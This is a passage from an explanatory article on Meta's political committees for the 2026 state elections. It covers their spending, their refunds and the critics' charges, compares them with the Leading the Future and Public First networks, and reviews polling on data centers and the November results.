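By March 31, Forge the Future had spent $1.36 million and Making Our Tomorrow had spent $694,332, for a total of $2.05 million. That was less than 40 percent of what the two committees had received. With the $1.2 million for Becerra, the total is about $3.25 million, or 5 percent of the $65 million.

This figure is a minimum, because the tax filings for the two committees cover only the first quarter and any other spending by META California would add to it. The online tracker missed the money for Becerra because it uses federal, Texas and Illinois records, not California's. It gives an even lower figure for Meta, $1.9 million through June 22, and lists META California as "dormant."

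Still, the gap in spending between Meta and the other networks is too wide for a few missing filings to explain. By the same tracker's count, Leading the Future had spent $26.3 million by late June, and the groups around Public First had spent $18.9 million. Meta had committed more money than either had spent, and most of it was still in ATEP's account when the company began taking some back that summer.

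### What the ads said

Forge the Future's ad for Hancock praised his efforts to keep taxes low and improve education, the Houston Chronicle reported. The ad did not mention AI or data centers. The newspaper could not immediately obtain the full ads for Ashby and Ligon.

Critics say that ads of this kind hide what the sponsor wants. The Texas Tribune described AI-backed committees that had "shrouded their connections to the industry" with generic names and ads that don't mention the technology. Its examples were committees in congressional races, such as Leading the Future's American Mission and the Jobs and Democracy PAC, which is aligned with Public First, so supporters of AI safeguards used these methods too. The description also fits Forge the Future, which has a similarly generic name.

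A simpler explanation for the silence is that campaign ads are meant to win votes, and Republican primary voters care about taxes. Polls cited by the Tribune also found that most voters are skeptical of AI and do not want data centers nearby, so an ad promoting either might have hurt Hancock. This does not fully answer the criticism, because a sponsor with an unpopular aim has the most reason to talk about something else.

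The sponsor was easier to identify. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) defines "dark money" groups as those that spend on elections without disclosing where the money came from. Meta's four committees don't fit that definition. In Texas, they must report their donors and payments to the state's ethics commission, and a committee's name must include any corporation that directly controls it. That naming rule would explain why Waltens found the group in the state's records as "Forge the Future Project with Meta." In California, ads by outside groups must name the committee's largest donors, and committees must report large expenditures within 24 hours as an election approaches. META California also includes the company's name.

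State reports mattered because the federal ones came too late. The federal tax filings for January to March could not be complete until after both primaries, but the tracker recorded Meta's gift in Texas on February 23, eight days before the vote. Voters who looked for the sponsor could find it in time, though the Hancock ad itself gave them no information about AI.

Meta names all four committees on its website. An earlier version of the page listed only ATEP and META California, which Meta called "newly formed." The company promises to publish its corporate political contributions twice a year and says it expects nothing in return for them. Waltens wrote that Meta had not publicly detailed its legislative priorities in Texas.

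Candidates, unlike voters, usually know who is paying. Ian Vandewalker, who studies money in politics at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Tribune that candidates notice who spends on their behalf, and that policymakers may become afraid to anger an industry that will spend again. Brian Roberts, a professor of government at the University of Texas at Austin, put less emphasis on persuasion, saying, "The strategy is to elect kindred spirits." Both were talking about Congress, but their reasoning also applies to a state legislature. Forge the Future's spending on the eight House incumbents fits Vandewalker's account better. The incumbents were likely to win anyway, so a few mailers could do little to change who sat in the Texas House, but all eight would know that Meta had helped.

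## Refunds, critics and the November 2026 election

Meta's committees returned $25 million to the company in the summer of 2026, months before the general election. ATEP, the national committee under Baker and Hilltop, paid back $22 million in two installments in July and August, and META California paid back $3 million in August. The New York Times reported the refunds on October 16, and Anastasakos summarized its findings the next day.

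### What the committees had left

The refunds reduced Meta's total contribution from $65 million to $40 million. ATEP gave back almost half of its money, and META California gave back 15 percent.

| Committee | Received | Refunded | Other known payments | Most it could have had left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATEP | $45 million | $22 million | $5.5 million to the two party committees | $17.5 million |
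| META California | $20 million | $3 million | $1.2 million for Xavier Becerra | $15.8 million |

The amounts in the last column are upper limits. They leave out salaries, consultants' fees and any unknown spending. The ATEP figure also assumes that the party committees, Forge the Future and Making Our Tomorrow, got all of their $5.5 million from ATEP. Together, those two committees had another $3.45 million at the end of March. The refunds were more than seven times the four committees' known spending of about $3.25 million.

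A Meta spokesperson told the Times that the refunds were part of "adjustments" and declined to answer further questions about them. Anastasakos does not mention Baker, so it is unclear whether he proposed the refunds, opposed them or simply carried them out.

*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis for The Intercept, found that AI super PACs had sharply cut their spending on congressional races after the primaries. Rick Claypool, a research director at the watchdog group Public Citizen, explained the retreat by saying that the companies "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout." Claypool was discussing other networks, but the timing of Meta's refunds fits his explanation, since the first came the month after most of Silicon Valley's favored candidates lost in California's June primary. Meta may also have seen no reason to leave tens of millions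 of dollars with ATEP, which had barely touched the money. Nobody at Meta has confirmed either explanation.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was more open about his own change of mind. He told staff that he had no plans to give Leading the Future a second $25 million and called the matter "so much of a distraction," according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026). Unlike Meta, he was not taking back money he had already given.

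### Money and lawmakers' votes

Some candidates for office criticized Meta directly. After the company's $65 million plan became public in February, a Democratic candidate for the US House told Common Dreams, a progressive news site, "We can't afford more corrupt politicians bought by Big Tech." Tom Steyer's campaign for governor of California made a similar charge about Meta's support for Becerra, one of Steyer's opponents.

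Watchdog groups have criticized the AI industry's super PACs as a whole. Tiffany Muller is president of End Citizens United, which wants to undo the Supreme Court ruling that allowed unlimited corporate spending. She told The Texas Tribune that AI super PACs choose their races deliberately and "are expecting a return on that investment." Public Citizen calls such committees "corporate supremacist" super PACs. These committees copy Fairshake, a cryptocurrency committee that spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024. Sledge says that under this model, an industry builds a very large fund to punish candidates who favor regulation and to support actual or potential allies in both parties.

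Meta's written policy is to give without expecting anything in return. Taken literally, this rules out paying a candidate for a promised vote, and none of these critics has produced evidence of such a bargain. But Meta also says it supports candidates who share its policy priorities, and a company can benefit from electing them without any bargain.

The political scientists the Tribune interviewed disagreed about whether the money changes how lawmakers vote. Brian Roberts thinks AI groups choose candidates who already agree with them. He added that new members of Congress may have little say over policy, because their influence depends on which party has the majority and which committees they join. Paul Jorgensen of the University of Texas Rio Grande Valley, who has written many papers finding that political money can sway members of both parties, said the money would "absolutely" influence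 what Congress decides about AI.

Roberts's account is a better reply to the charge of bribery than to the concern about influence. If a company's money helps elect people who agree with it, the legislature moves toward the company's position even if no lawmaker changes a vote. But the money has this effect only if it decides some races, and most of Forge the Future's winners in Texas were likely to win anyway. A better test will come in January 2027, when the Texas legislature meets. The leaders of both chambers have put data centers among their priorities for the session.

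### A company and its regulators

Meta owns AI data center campuses in Texas, so some of the candidates it supported there could soon vote on rules for those campuses. Critics object to a company having such a large part in choosing the people who regulate it, even if none of those candidates owes Meta anything.

Campaign Legal Center, which brought the 2018 complaint against Baker's 45Committee, has made the fullest version of this case. It argues that a few companies and investors can dominate the debate about their own regulation, and compares AI companies with oil and drug companies, which have spent heavily on elections and lobbying for decades. The group wants stricter disclosure and better enforcement of the rule that outside spending be independent of candidates. Its larger aim is to overturn the legal framework that lets companies and billionaires spend without limit. Its argument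 covers the whole industry, and the donors it singled out were from OpenAI, Anthropic and Andreessen Horowitz, not Meta.

Defenders of this spending usually say that it is legal and goes to both parties. Meta did give equal amounts to its Republican and Democratic committees in early 2026, which is a good answer to anyone who suspects it of working for one party. The defense is weaker against Campaign Legal Center, which thinks the law itself is wrong and sees support for both parties as part of the problem. Jorgensen took a similar view, describing the bipartisan spending as an attempt to get "some kind of uniform pro-AI message" into both parties.

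A stronger argument for Meta's defenders is that political advertising has limits, because voters still choose and opponents can advertise too. The June Democratic primary for New York's 12th Congressional District was an extreme case. According to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026), Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, the state legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, while Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost despite the larger spending on his side, and the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. But the race is a poor guide to state legislative primaries, where there may be no rival network and a few hundred thousand dollars can pay for much of the advertising that voters see.

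### Public First and Leading the Future

Campaign Legal Center wants less corporate money in elections, while Public First has raised its own money to oppose Leading the Future, the industry's largest network. Public First started a few months after that network, with the stated goal of countering its influence.

Public First Action is a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors. Two super PACs are aligned with it: Jobs and Democracy, for Democrats, and Defending Our Values, for Republicans. Public First Action wants states to keep their authority over AI. It also wants the law to protect employees who expose dangerous activity at AI companies, and to require developers of advanced AI to tell lawmakers in advance what they are doing. In July 2026 it announced a $15 million project to build support for AI safeguards among conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action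 launches $15 million conservative AI project*).

| | Meta's committees | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main known donors | Meta | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman | Anthropic, Dario Amodei |
| Elections | State | Mostly congressional | Mostly congressional |
| Stated aim | State officials who favor AI development | Light regulation under one national standard | Stronger safeguards, with states free to make rules |

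Leading the Future and Meta both object to a patchwork of state laws. Leading the Future wants Congress to override those laws, while Meta's committees try to influence who is elected to the legislatures that write them. The two networks have separate donors and managers, and Baker has no known role in Leading the Future.

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has given Public First Action at least $20 million on the condition that the nonprofit not spend it on elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million of his own money to one of the network's super PACs, according to Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*. The company's condition does not apply to his gift. The condition may also limit election spending less than it appears to, because if Anthropic's money pays for the nonprofit's research and lobbying,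 the nonprofit can spend more of its other donations on campaigns.

This funding has exposed Public First to the same criticism as Meta, that it serves an AI company. Molly White, a writer who tracks technology money in politics, treats the network as one side of a dispute within the industry. In *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) calls it the "Anthropic-backed, self-described 'AI safety' faction of AI money." Campaign Legal Center also accuses Anthropic, among other companies, of buying influence.

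In Public First's defense, the rules it supports would apply to Anthropic too. Companies don't usually pay to have duties imposed on themselves, so this is some evidence that Anthropic believes in the rules. It is not conclusive, because a rich company can afford paperwork that might slow a smaller competitor, and a reputation for safety can help sell a product. The network's candidates also don't always share its aims. Defending Our Values spent about $234,000 on Alex Mealer, a Republican running for Congress in Texas. She told the Tribune that she wanted "clear, uniform regulations across the country" and would help put President Trump's AI framework into law. Under that framework, Congress would override burdensome state rules, which Public First wants to preserve.

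### Public opinion on AI and data centers

Polls in 2026 found strong opposition to AI data centers. In a Gallup poll cited by Campaign Legal Center, 70 percent of Americans opposed building them in their own area, mostly out of concern for the environment and their quality of life. *Big Tech’s Millions Backfired in the Midterms*, an In These Times article by Maegan Llerena and Theo Oshiro, cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 56 percent of voters considered data centers a key issue in their choice for Congress. Llerena and Oshiro are organizers with Make the Road Action, a group that campaigned against technology companies' political influence. The group's canvassers found that more than 77 percent of the voters they surveyed in northeastern Pennsylvania were worried about the growth of data centers. That figure is weak evidence of opinion in the rest of the country, because the area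 has many data center projects and the group has a position on them.

On November 3, voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Communities usually vote on such a question only after residents have objected, so these places were probably more hostile to data centers than average, but it is hard to attribute such a lopsided result to that.

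These polls don't measure support for the state laws that ATEP's backers criticize. Someone can oppose a nearby data center because of its water use and have no opinion about whether Colorado or Congress should regulate automated hiring. The polls are more relevant to Meta's desire for policies that make it easier to build infrastructure.

### The November results

Becerra, who received more of Meta's money than any other known candidate, won the California governor's race. The Associated Press called it shortly after the polls closed. *Xavier Becerra elected as California’s next governor, AP projects* (Bradley and Fortin-Caldera, 2026) reported that night that he had nearly 60 percent of the vote against the Republican Steve Hilton.

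Meta probably had little to do with the size of this victory. California is heavily Democratic, and people already expected Becerra to win by the time he and Hilton had come first and second in the June primary. The money could have mattered more in the spring. *It's official* (Kuang, 2026) reports that eight months before the election, Becerra was polling so badly that he was under pressure to quit. The leading Democrat left the race in April over sexual assault allegations, and party insiders and interest groups began backing Becerra. Meta was one of many that helped him, and its effect cannot be separated from theirs.

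It is also uncertain what Meta will get from Becerra's victory. He avoided sweeping promises, and Kuang, who was not writing about AI in particular, thinks he is unlikely to depart far from Gavin Newsom's policies. If that is true of AI as well, Meta has helped to elect a governor who will keep SB 53, the frontier-model law it lobbied against. But Newsom also vetoed bills that he thought went too far, and Meta may have wanted only a governor who would keep doing that.

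The other nominees Meta backed were running for state offices, including Paul Kendrick, an Illinois Democrat, and the eleven Texas Republicans who had won their primaries with Forge the Future's support. Sataua and White counted only congressional races, so their tallies exclude these candidates. A Republican nomination in Texas did not guarantee victory in 2026. White reports that the Democrat James Talarico won the state's US Senate race, and Democrats had planned to contest Janie Lopez's seat in the Texas House.

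Even a complete list of winners would be a poor measure of what Meta's money achieved. White describes a "back the winners" strategy among cryptocurrency groups, which spend small sums on candidates who are almost certain to win. This can buy or reward loyalty, and it also raises the groups' win rate. Forge the Future's modest spending on eight incumbents in the Texas House resembles this strategy, whatever its purpose was.

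The congressional results were bad for the other AI networks. Groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, by Sataua's count. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by more than four points. Leading the Future started with about $100 million and finished the election with just over $20 million. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

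Leading the Future had also avoided most of the close races. Sledge found that only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general elections by late October. That figure comes from federal records of congressional races and mostly covers Leading the Future and Public First. It does not cover Baker's work, because Meta's committees spent on state elections.

Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts," but its own record was mixed. It spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Republican congressman from Colorado who lost, and supported Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, whose family once financed Baker's super PACs and who won. But Scott Singer in Florida and Rhett Marques in Alabama both lost after Public First's Republican arm spent more than $850,000 on each. Most Republicans supported by either side lost, which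 suggests that a strong year for Democrats explains much of the outcome and that voters were not simply choosing between two AI policies.

Llerena and Oshiro go further and conclude that rejecting technology companies' money helped candidates win. They point to Will Lawrence, a Democrat who took a closely divided House district in Michigan after campaigning to hold AI companies accountable. His victory shows that such a campaign could succeed in a competitive district, but he too was a Democrat in a Democratic year. Becerra's victory fits their argument less well, because he won both the primary and the general election even though Steyer had attacked him over Meta's support before the primary.
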